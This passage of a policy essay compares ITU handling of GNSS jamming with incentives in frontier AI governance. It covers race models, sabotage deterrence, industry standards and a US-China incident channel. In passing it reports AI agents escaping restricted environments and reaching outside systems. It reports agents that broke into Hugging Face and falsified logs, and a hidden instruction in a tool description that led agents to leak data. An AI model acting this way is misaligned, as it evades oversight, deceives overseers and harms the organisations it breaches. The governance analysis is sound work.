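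The interference was worse in March 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported jamming and spoofing every day, and in some areas spoofing made up half of all the interference. They now observed interference at low altitudes and on the ground as well as at high altitudes, which suggests that some transmitters were closer or better placed than before. Latvia had received no answer to its reports.

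Russia and Lithuania discussed the interference in an online meeting on 12 March that the Bureau attended. The Russian officials did not dispute where the interference came from. They said it was meant to protect nuclear power stations and other sites from attackers who used satellite navigation, not to disrupt services in neighbouring countries. They also said that the source might be military installations operating under Article 48, and that Russia had taken steps to minimise the effects abroad. Lithuania replied that No. 203 still required Russia to prevent harmful interference.

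Their legal disagreement is about whether Russia is doing everything possible. It could perhaps use less power, aim its antennas away from the border or transmit only during attacks. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these measures would leave the power stations exposed, and Russia has no reason to show them. But even if Russia does need the jamming, that does not explain why it has not answered Latvia's letters.

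The officials at the meeting may not have been able to change much. They explained that a separate authority decided the signals' strength and duration, and that discussions between ministries would take three to six months. The ITU system relies on each administration to control the transmitters in its country, and this administration apparently could not control the ones causing the interference. One Board member, Jianjun Cheng, suggested writing to a higher authority in Russia, but the Board left this out of its decision.

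In early July Lithuania was still regularly detecting jamming and spoofing, and Russia had not answered Lithuania's latest reports. The Board again urged Russia to prevent such transmissions and asked the Bureau to support further meetings.

The usual incentives are small compared with what Russia can gain from jamming. As a rough example, suppose jamming lowers the yearly risk of losing a plant worth 500 million euros by 10 percentage points. That protection is worth 50 million euros a year for one site, not counting any lives saved. Other countries bear most of the harm to Baltic airlines. Russia's own pilots and drivers suffer too, but its government evidently accepts that. To persuade Russia to stop, its neighbours would have to withhold something it values more than the protection of all its sites together, and they already cut most of their trade and transport links with it after 2022.

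Technology could make jamming less useful. Mantellassi says militaries justify adding AI to weapons partly on the grounds that it lets a jammed drone navigate and select targets without a radio link. If such drones became common, jamming would protect a power station less but disturb airliners as much as before. Governments might respond by jamming less or by transmitting stronger jamming signals.

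### Why Israel's neighbours got a result

In 2024 Jordan complained that sources west of its borders were interfering with GNSS receivers, and Egypt later made a similar complaint. Israel told the Board in early 2025 that it had found no source on its territory matching the descriptions. The Bureau then arranged meetings between Israel and each of the two countries on 10 July 2025.

After the meetings, Israel promised to transmit only when there was an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical national infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. The Board had received no further complaint by its November 2025 meeting and considered the cases resolved. The promise left Israel free to jam in an emergency but could greatly reduce the harm, since one 15-minute transmission a day would disturb receivers for about 1 per cent of the time.

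This was easier for Israel than for Russia. Missile and drone attacks on Israel tended to come in bursts, often with some warning, so Israel could switch on its transmitters when it needed them. Russia faced Ukrainian drones almost every night over a much larger territory. It told Lithuania that ending the interference was inseparable from ending the threats, a position that would make any fixed time limit hard for it to accept.

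Israel also had more to gain than Russia from good relations with the countries that complained. It has peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan, sells gas to both and cooperates with them on security. Neither was supporting Israel's enemy in a war, whereas Russia regards the Baltic states as hostile because they arm Ukraine. The interference had also affected Israeli drivers and airlines, so limiting it helped people at home.

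But Israel may have transmitted less in those months simply because it faced fewer attacks. Its twelve-day war with Iran had ended in late June 2025, about two weeks before the meetings, and a ceasefire in Gaza followed in October.

The war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran in early 2026 was a harder test. Gaur reports more jamming and spoofing in the Gulf of Aden and the Strait of Hormuz during the war, and the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record in the Middle East. These waters are far from Israel's borders with Egypt and Jordan, and several armed forces were active there. The Board's decisions of March and July 2026 include no new complaint from Egypt or Jordan. Israel may have kept to its limit, or its neighbours may have put up with more interference while missiles were flying overhead. Measurements near the border during the war would be better evidence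 than the lack of complaints.

### Publicity, votes and the Doha conference

The ITU has also tried to embarrass jammers. In March 2025 the Board asked the Bureau for a public web page on GNSS interference, which was online by November. The page names the countries where complainants have located the sources, reproduces the Board's decisions and lists the applicable rules.

Since 2022, a separate procedure under Resolution 119 has let a state ask the Board to publish its case on the Board's website. Jordan asked in 2024, but the Board called the request premature because the governments concerned were still going to act. Iran's complaint about Starlink has such a page. In March 2026, a Board member proposed a page for the Baltic cases, but another member pointed out that none of the affected countries had requested one.

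Publicity may work on a government that denies causing interference or wants a reputation for keeping its word. Israel went from finding no source to accepting a limit within months as the Board prepared the page, but the direct meetings probably mattered more. Russia no longer disputes where the Baltic interference comes from and defends it as necessary, so a page identifying the source adds no new information.

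The heads of the ITU, the International Maritime Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) issued a joint appeal in March 2025 to protect satellite navigation. That autumn, ICAO's assembly of member states condemned Russia and North Korea by name for interfering with it. The condemnation mattered politically because it came from governments, whereas the Board's members serve as individuals. But ICAO cannot switch off a transmitter either, and the Baltic states reported more interference the following March.

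States can also vote against a jammer. Russia lost both elections in Doha on 16 November 2026, receiving 72 votes for the Council and 58 for its Board candidate, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). About four in ten of the 179 states at the conference were therefore still willing to put Russia on the Council after two years of findings against it. Some of the others may have withheld their votes because of concerns about digital standards. UNN's *РФ стремится получить руководящие должности в телекоммуникационном агентстве ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says Western diplomats feared before the vote that Russia would gain influence over those standards.

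In the same election, Jorūnė Mikulėnaitė-Baušienė of Lithuania won one of the Board's two seats for Western Europe from 2027. She will not be able to help decide Lithuania's case, because the ITU Constitution bars Board members from intervening in decisions that directly concern their own administration.

The priorities that IT-Online lists from Doha include making satellite systems more resilient through research, technical assistance and sharing good practice, but not the stronger measures Lithuania had proposed. Better receivers and backup navigation would make jamming less effective, and a country can install them without the jammer's consent. However, the victims would have to pay for the equipment.

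## Does developing frontier AI create anything like mutual interference?

Five conditions help radio agreements hold. A station that moves onto its neighbour's channel ruins its own service too, and the harm starts at once. The neighbour can usually trace the interference and can retaliate, and a government that follows the procedure gets a recorded right. Compliance is worse where some of these conditions are missing, as with jamming and Italy's FM stations.

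Suppose frontier AI developers, or their governments, agree to limit the computing power used to train any model, and one of them secretly uses ten times that limit.

A developer that breaks a rule on frontier AI does not make its rivals' models work any worse. It gets a better model to use or sell, and suffers only if it loses control of the model or if somebody misuses the model in a way that harms the developer too. A station that broadcasts on an occupied channel is sure to lose listeners, but this developer faces only a risk, and experts disagree widely about how large that risk is. The developer may also benefit long before it suffers any harm, since a better model can attract customers within weeks of its release, while a loss of control might come much later or never.

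Since the breach disturbs nobody at first, no victim complains. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and notes the objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. Katzke and Futerman (2024), however, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state could hardly hide the energy use, buildings, chip supplies and researchers of a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival would probably notice the data centre, but could not tell from a satellite photograph whether its chips were being used for such a project or to serve ordinary customers.

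A rival that discovers the breach can exceed the limit too. This may restore its position, but it also adds to the danger the limit was meant to reduce, so the rival harms itself by retaliating. Retaliation may also come too late. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, treats the arrival of AI that can replace people in most intellectual work as a single event that ends the game. After that, there is no next round in which others can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate.

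A developer that keeps to the limit also gets nothing like an entry in the Master Register, and any rival may overtake it. Someone would have to create a benefit for complying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), for example, describes a pact in which the leading state shares other discoveries with a lagging state that gives up one technology.

An agreed limit on training therefore lacks most of the incentives that keep radio stations on separate frequencies. A developer might still follow the limit out of fear of its own system.

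### Why developers might race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

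Suppose skill also ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and each of two teams considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, both teams take half the possible care, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the probability is 80 per cent. If there are only two teams, and each minds the other's success half as much, both take full care and the probability of disaster is zero.

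In the model, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two hostile teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. Radio stations, by contrast, need to know each other's channels to avoid interference. But a government that verifies a limit on training learns whether its rival is complying, not how skilled it is, and nothing in the model suggests that this would make a race worse.

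*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. The state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. But according to Hatz, the same work also shows that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

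Some experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but the player who chose it accumulated a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players chose it partly because their opponent did or because they feared falling behind, and a taste for risk alone did not explain their choices.

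Players in this experiment bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, much as a radio collision harms the station that causes it, but this did not reliably prevent those choices. The players had far less at stake than a developer that fears a catastrophe, so the result may not apply to frontier AI developers.

### Why a developer might hold back

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that its first owner could defeat any rival's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is a mistake. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, so losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. A decisive lead would also require very fast progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and fast progress leaves little time to learn how to control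 the system. They add that a rival might attack before the project was finished, and that the few people in charge of a successful system would have enormous power over their own country.

In their example, which uses invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, as in an assurance game.

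One of their own examples shows how a state might race anyway. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build it, because the first risk is smaller. If they consider extinction more than twice as bad, and expect China to keep control of its system, they will hold back.

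The model in *Racing to the Precipice* largely excludes this second possibility. No team can lose more from a disaster than a safe victory is worth, and the most hostile teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How much a catastrophe must cost

A simple example with invented figures shows how much depends on this judgement. Developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep to the agreed limit, each has an even chance of winning. If one rushes alone, it wins with probability 0.8 but adds a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which each side loses L. If both rush, their chances are even again and the added risk is 7 per cent. The table lists A's expected result first.

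| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 20 − 0.05L, 80 − 0.05L |
| A rushes | 80 − 0.05L, 20 − 0.05L | 50 − 0.07L, 50 − 0.07L |

If B holds back, A gains 30 by rushing and loses 0.05L, so A does better by rushing when L is below 600. If B rushes, A still gains 30 by rushing but adds only 2 percentage points to the risk, so A does better by rushing when L is below 1,500.

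| L | Both hold back | One rushes alone: its result | One rushes alone: the other's result | Both rush | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 65 | 5 | 29 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | −30 | −20 | Assurance game |
| 2,000 | 50 | −20 | −80 | −90 | Holding back is best whatever the other does |

When L is between 600 and 1,500, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If L is 700, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 76 per cent chance that B will too. That threshold falls to 33 per cent when L is 1,000 and to about 5 per cent when L is 1,400. A developer that is very afraid of a catastrophe therefore needs little trust in its rival to justify holding back.

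Nobody can measure L in advance, so each side acts on its own estimate, and the estimates may differ. If A puts L at 300 and B puts it at 1,000, A will rush, and B will rush too if it expects A to. If B puts L at 2,000, B will hold back while A rushes, so the side that takes the danger more seriously will probably lose the race. By contrast, engineers on both sides of a border can calculate radio interference from the same technical data.

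Beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe matter just as much. If A trusts its own engineers and thinks rushing alone would add a risk of only 1 per cent, A gains from rushing as long as L is below 3,000. For a company, L may also be much smaller than the total damage, because a company that goes bankrupt after an accident loses only its own value and its victims bear the rest. Unless the catastrophe also harms its owners and staff, the company is much like a powerful transmitter that interferes with its neighbours but receives no interference from them.

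The example adapts the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which has only two types of game. Their model assumes that the risk is the same whether one side rushes or both do, so a state always does better to rush if its rival does. In the example, the risk is 2 percentage points higher when both rush, so a sufficiently frightened developer can do better by holding back even if its rival rushes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

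Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar results with a different formula. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome when a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each state does best to pause whatever its rival does. These thresholds are lower than the 6 and 15 in the example above, partly because Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

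They also find a fourth outcome when one state is ahead. The leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the other state races because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader.

In their view, states increasingly see the danger, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from AI researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is good evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

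Better detection could make up for weaker fear. Suppose B starts rushing as soon as it notices a breach, and let q be the probability that the race ends before then. A can expect q(80 − 0.05L) + (1 − q)(50 − 0.07L) if it cheats and 50 if it keeps to the limit. If B never notices in time, q is 1 and A does better by cheating as long as L is below 600, as before. That threshold falls to 250 if q is one half, and to about 44 if q is one tenth.

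B's threat is credible when L is below 1,500, because B then does better by joining the race than by letting A run alone. But this assumes that B can catch up fully. If A's early start gives it a lasting lead, the threat will deter A less. Detection also needs methods that both sides trust, which Abraham and colleagues consider essential even where both sides would prefer to cooperate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

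In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use of its frontier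 models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

No treaty required these pauses, and neither company made its pause depend on a rival stopping too. They are therefore evidence that a developer may hold back when its own system alarms it. But a developer gives up little by pausing briefly. Suppose 11 days without training reduced its chance of winning from 50 to 49 per cent, which would lower its expected payoff by 1 in the example. Even with L at only 300, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than a third of a percentage point. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma might therefore pause for 11 days and still refuse to observe a limit for years.

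The companies also had more ordinary reasons to stop. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, its developer may face lawsuits, new regulation and worried customers. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A training run that exceeds an agreed limit may have no identifiable victims like these.

Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

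In the example, a developer that estimated L at above 1,500 would hold back even if its rivals rushed. Anthropic's new policy could reflect a somewhat lower estimate of L and a lack of trust that rivals would stop, or it could reflect less worry than before.

A third explanation is that Anthropic expects a competitor's system to be more dangerous than its own. The example leaves this out because it assumes both developers are equally careful. A developer that considers itself the most careful may think it reduces the risk by staying ahead. But several developers can believe this at once, and then all of them will keep developing frontier AI.

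The pledge concerned future dangers, and Anthropic withdrew it months before the summer's pauses. Both companies stopped some of their work once they had evidence that their own agents were getting out. This suggests that specific incidents restrain developers more than general fears do, although two companies in one year are a small sample. If so, restraint will come too late to prevent any catastrophe that gives no warning.

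### Would threats of sabotage help?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can create the missing mutual harm by threatening each other's AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

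Rivals would start with espionage. They could then recruit insiders or send hackers to secretly damage the training process, so that the finished model performed badly. If this failed, they could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could not protect their projects well enough to escape this threat. Missiles can reach data centres above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing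 in secret.

The threat of sabotage would make beliefs about L matter less. Suppose L is 300, so rushing alone is worth 65 to A, while keeping to the limit is worth 50. Suppose also that if B disables A's project before it can cause a catastrophe, A's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent. Rushing is then worse for A than keeping to the limit if B's sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time. Even if A sees no danger at all, a success rate above one half is enough to make rushing worse. An agreement that relied on this threat would be self-enforcing, because no outside authority would have to act.

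But B must also be willing to attack. With L at 300, successful sabotage improves B's expected result from 5 to 80, a gain of 75. If an airstrike carried a 10 per cent risk of a war that would lower B's result by 1,000, the expected loss of 100 would exceed the gain. A could guess this and ignore the threat. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more kinds of cyberattack on AI projects, since these are less likely than airstrikes to start a war.

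They praise some of these attacks for leaving few signs of intrusion. That limits the diplomatic damage, but it also weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames a bad training run on its own software does not learn that cheating leads to punishment. They try to solve this by having states publicize their readiness to attack in advance. A government that has done so may then be blamed for failures it did not cause.

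Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage can stop progress, because AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which MAIM would hardly affect. They also warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's attack as one of the dangers of racing, since a state might wrongly believe it could keep a limited strike from growing into a larger war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race could make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war. It also cites David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, who wrote in 2025 about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

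Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs careful management and should not last for decades. They want states to agree on how they would respond to each kind of attack, keep large data centres away from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. But if inspectors could reliably tell the two apart, one of their objections to a treaty would no longer apply. Sabotage might then be useful mainly as a threat against a state that refused inspection.

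In radio, the closest parallel to MAIM is jamming. If Russia's complaint to the Board is correct, Russia and Ukraine have jammed each other's satellite signals without deterring each other. They were already at war, which makes deterrence harder than it would be between the United States and China in peacetime. But their case shows that the ability to retaliate may not deter either side when each thinks its survival is at stake, and many supporters of an AI race think the stakes are that high.

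MAIM also does little to restrain competition between companies in the same country. The American government could threaten a Chinese data centre, but OpenAI could not sabotage Anthropic without committing a crime. Even if Washington and Beijing deterred each other, Washington would still have to enforce the limit on its own companies, much as it uses licences to make satellite operators follow the radio rules.

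## Which AI governance tasks do enforce themselves?

A limit on training would need an enforcer, but AI companies already follow some common rules that no government imposes. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) offers a rough guide to which rules work this way. It argues that market forces and other pressures can spread a standard once it exists, but that the market does little for standards on fundamental research and other work far from commercial sale. The table sorts the main tasks by who gains from them and the consequences of a breach.

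| Task | Who gains by complying | What a breach costs the violator | Would rivals still comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for agents and tools | Every firm that wants connections | Lost connections, at once | Yes |
| Formats for content labels | Firms that want others to read their labels | Nobody can read the label | Yes on format, less on honesty |
| Identification of agents | Websites, and agents they welcome | Blocking, if the site notices | Some would |
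| Reports on incidents and vulnerabilities | Mostly the recipients | Other firms' reports, if they notice | In small groups |
| Common test methods | Customers, and developers with good results | Less credible results | Yes on method, less on effort |
| Protection of model weights | The owner and the public | Theft of its own product | Yes, but they may spend too little |
| Delays in release | The public | Rivals release too | For a short time |
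| Capability thresholds | The public | Little, if the developer runs the test | Doubtful |
| Limits on training | The public | Little, unless a rival finds out or the model causes harm | Doubtful |
| Honest reports of dangerous results | The public and other developers | Nothing, unless the result leaks | Doubtful |

### Protocols for agents and tools

An AI agent is a program that uses tools such as a calendar, a database or a shop's ordering system to carry out tasks. If ten AI applications each needed a connector for each of 1,000 tools, programmers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a common protocol, they would need to write only one for each application and one for each tool, or 1,010 in all.

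Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted its competitor's design four months later, and Google followed. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI had reason to adopt the protocol because its products could then use tools that other people had already built. If OpenAI had refused, it would have gone without those connections and done Anthropic little harm.

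Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, also support the protocol. This fits the point Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that companies in rival countries may cooperate to keep their products compatible and stay in important markets. They also find that shared protocols are among the more suitable subjects for joint research between rival states, although a partner could hide a backdoor in infrastructure that both sides build.

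Rival standards exist for purchases by AI agents. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one protocol in September 2025, and Google published another in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers. Each group would like everyone to use its own, as two states may both want the better channel. But a shop can support both protocols, whereas two stations cannot share a frequency. A shop will add the less popular protocol if it brings in 20,000 euros a year and costs 5,000 to support. Two standards can therefore coexist without much harm, and nobody needs a treaty to choose between them.

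The Model Context Protocol makes connections work but does not make them safe. Security researchers showed in 2025 that a tool could follow the protocol exactly and still hide instructions in its description that led an agent to leak a user's data. An attacker has reason to follow the protocol, because otherwise the attack would not reach anyone.

### Labels that show where content came from

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, maintains a format for recording how a picture, video or sound file was made. The software or camera attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file so that later changes can be detected. Google and OpenAI joined the coalition's steering committee in 2024.

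A company that wants others to read its labels on AI-generated content gains by using a format they already support, so the format is self-enforcing among companies that have decided to label. The decision to label may need a law, because a company that adds no label loses much less than one that ignores an agent protocol. Its pictures still open normally, and some customers may even prefer them without a label. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 and has its own metadata standard. The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks. A company that sells in both markets can put two records in one file, so the difference adds little work.

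The signature shows who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but the record may have been false from the start. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its cameras' C2PA records after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it had not taken. Nikon had good reason to act, because news organisations would not pay for a signature they could not trust. A propagandist who signs false records under a disposable name has no reputation to protect. Readers can refuse to trust unknown signers, but then somebody has to decide which signers to trust, even if everyone uses the common format.

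### Should an agent say who it is?

Website owners increasingly want to know whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent, and whose agent it is. One method, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent sign its requests with a cryptographic key so that the website can verify the signature. OpenAI uses it for ChatGPT's agent. An honest agent operator gains if websites admit its agent and block impostors.

But websites may also use the information to block the agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon while disguised as an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to access the site as the customer.

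Suppose an agent that identifies itself can use 70 of 100 websites. A disguised agent can use all 100, but only 40 if the websites discover the disguise. Disguise gives access to more websites on average if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. If websites admitted identified agents to 90 of the 100, that threshold would fall to 17 per cent. Websites can therefore encourage agents to identify themselves by admitting more of those that comply, while a website that blocks every agent it recognises encourages disguise.

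Identification also works only if operators control their agents. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Agents that falsify logs are unlikely to sign their requests, so the most dangerous visitors would probably go unidentified. Signatures from other agents would still help a website decide which traffic to examine.

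### Reports on incidents and vulnerabilities

Companies have a strong reason to report a flaw in software they use but cannot repair, because they need the supplier to fix it. They have less reason to report a flaw in their own models, because they risk bad publicity and lawsuits while helping competitors avoid the same problem.

Suppose two developers each find one flaw a year that affects both, and each report benefits the recipient by 5 units and sets the sender back 2. If both report, each gains 3, but a developer that receives a report and sends none gains 5, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If each stops reporting once the other has stopped, a developer does better to keep reporting as long as it values next year's benefit at least 40 per cent as much as this year's.

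A small group can make information sharing work. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities and threats. Cihon had suggested that standards could let competing laboratories be partly open in this way without encouraging a race. However, a member that hides a flaw looks the same as one that found nothing, so the others can punish a member for never reporting but will rarely know that a particular report is missing.

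Governments can also compete over who learns of a flaw first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program widely used around the world, and told the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A state's hackers can use an unrepaired flaw, so a government may not want to tell a rival about it even when both countries run the same software.

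### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments had held their first AI dialogue shortly before, during trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

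The recipient of a warning clearly gains. The sender may gain too, if the other side would otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese network. If China traced the intrusion without having been warned, retaliation and mistrust might do the United States 100 units of harm, whereas admitting the accident would do 20, through embarrassment and lost secrets. The United States does better to warn China if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that China would trace the intrusion anyway. This reason to warn disappears when an incident is likely enough to stay hidden.

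China would also have to believe the warning. A state could launch a cyberattack and then call it an accident, so China might ask for technical evidence that the United States would rather keep secret. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

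Triolo also said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree when to notify each other. One likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce many more alerts, and frequent alerts would show before a crisis whether the channel worked.

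On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

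The plan has outlasted at least some new disputes. On 16 November the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the governments had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Relations worsened again on 30 November, when Washington warned American companies of growing risks in China and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

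So far this is evidence that both governments want a channel and to be seen wanting one. A stronger test will be whether either government uses it to send a warning that embarrasses itself.

### Common tests and the protection of model weights

A developer with good results gains from a test that customers know and competitors also use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic even tested some of each other's models. But a developer can use the common test and still mislead people about its product. In April 2025, Meta entered a tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking based on users' votes, and released a different version. Other developers noticed within days because both versions were public. They would have found it much harder to check a test that Meta ran on an unreleased model.

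Tests for dangerous abilities are also harder to share than tests of general quality. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may reveal information that governments keep secret for security reasons. The market has not supplied shared tests for these abilities. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites Cihon's finding that international AI standards work had focused mainly on market efficiency and ethical concerns.

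Developers have their own incentive to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can try to remove its safeguards. But the owner may spend too little on security because other people would bear part of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost the owner 2 billion euros and everyone else 8 billion, and better security would cost 300 million and reduce the chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. The owner would save only 200 million on average, so it would not buy the security, although the total saving would be 1 billion. A developer that publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama, has no reason to pay for such protection.

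States might help each other secure their AI models. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The US government may similarly want Chinese developers to keep dangerous models away from criminals. But better security would also keep out American spies, and a government that hoped to deter its rival by threatening sabotage would want the rival's data centres to stay vulnerable.

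### Where a secret breach pays

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identify the functions that each goal of international governance would require. An institution meant to harmonise regulation would have to set standards and help countries implement them. One meant to manage dangers from rivalry between states would have to monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips. They think adequate monitoring across the main geopolitical divides would be very difficult, and they list getting states to take part as an open question.

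These tasks need monitoring because a developer can gain from a breach that others do not see. For example, a developer that exceeds a limit on training gets a better model, and rivals may mistake the extra computing for ordinary business.

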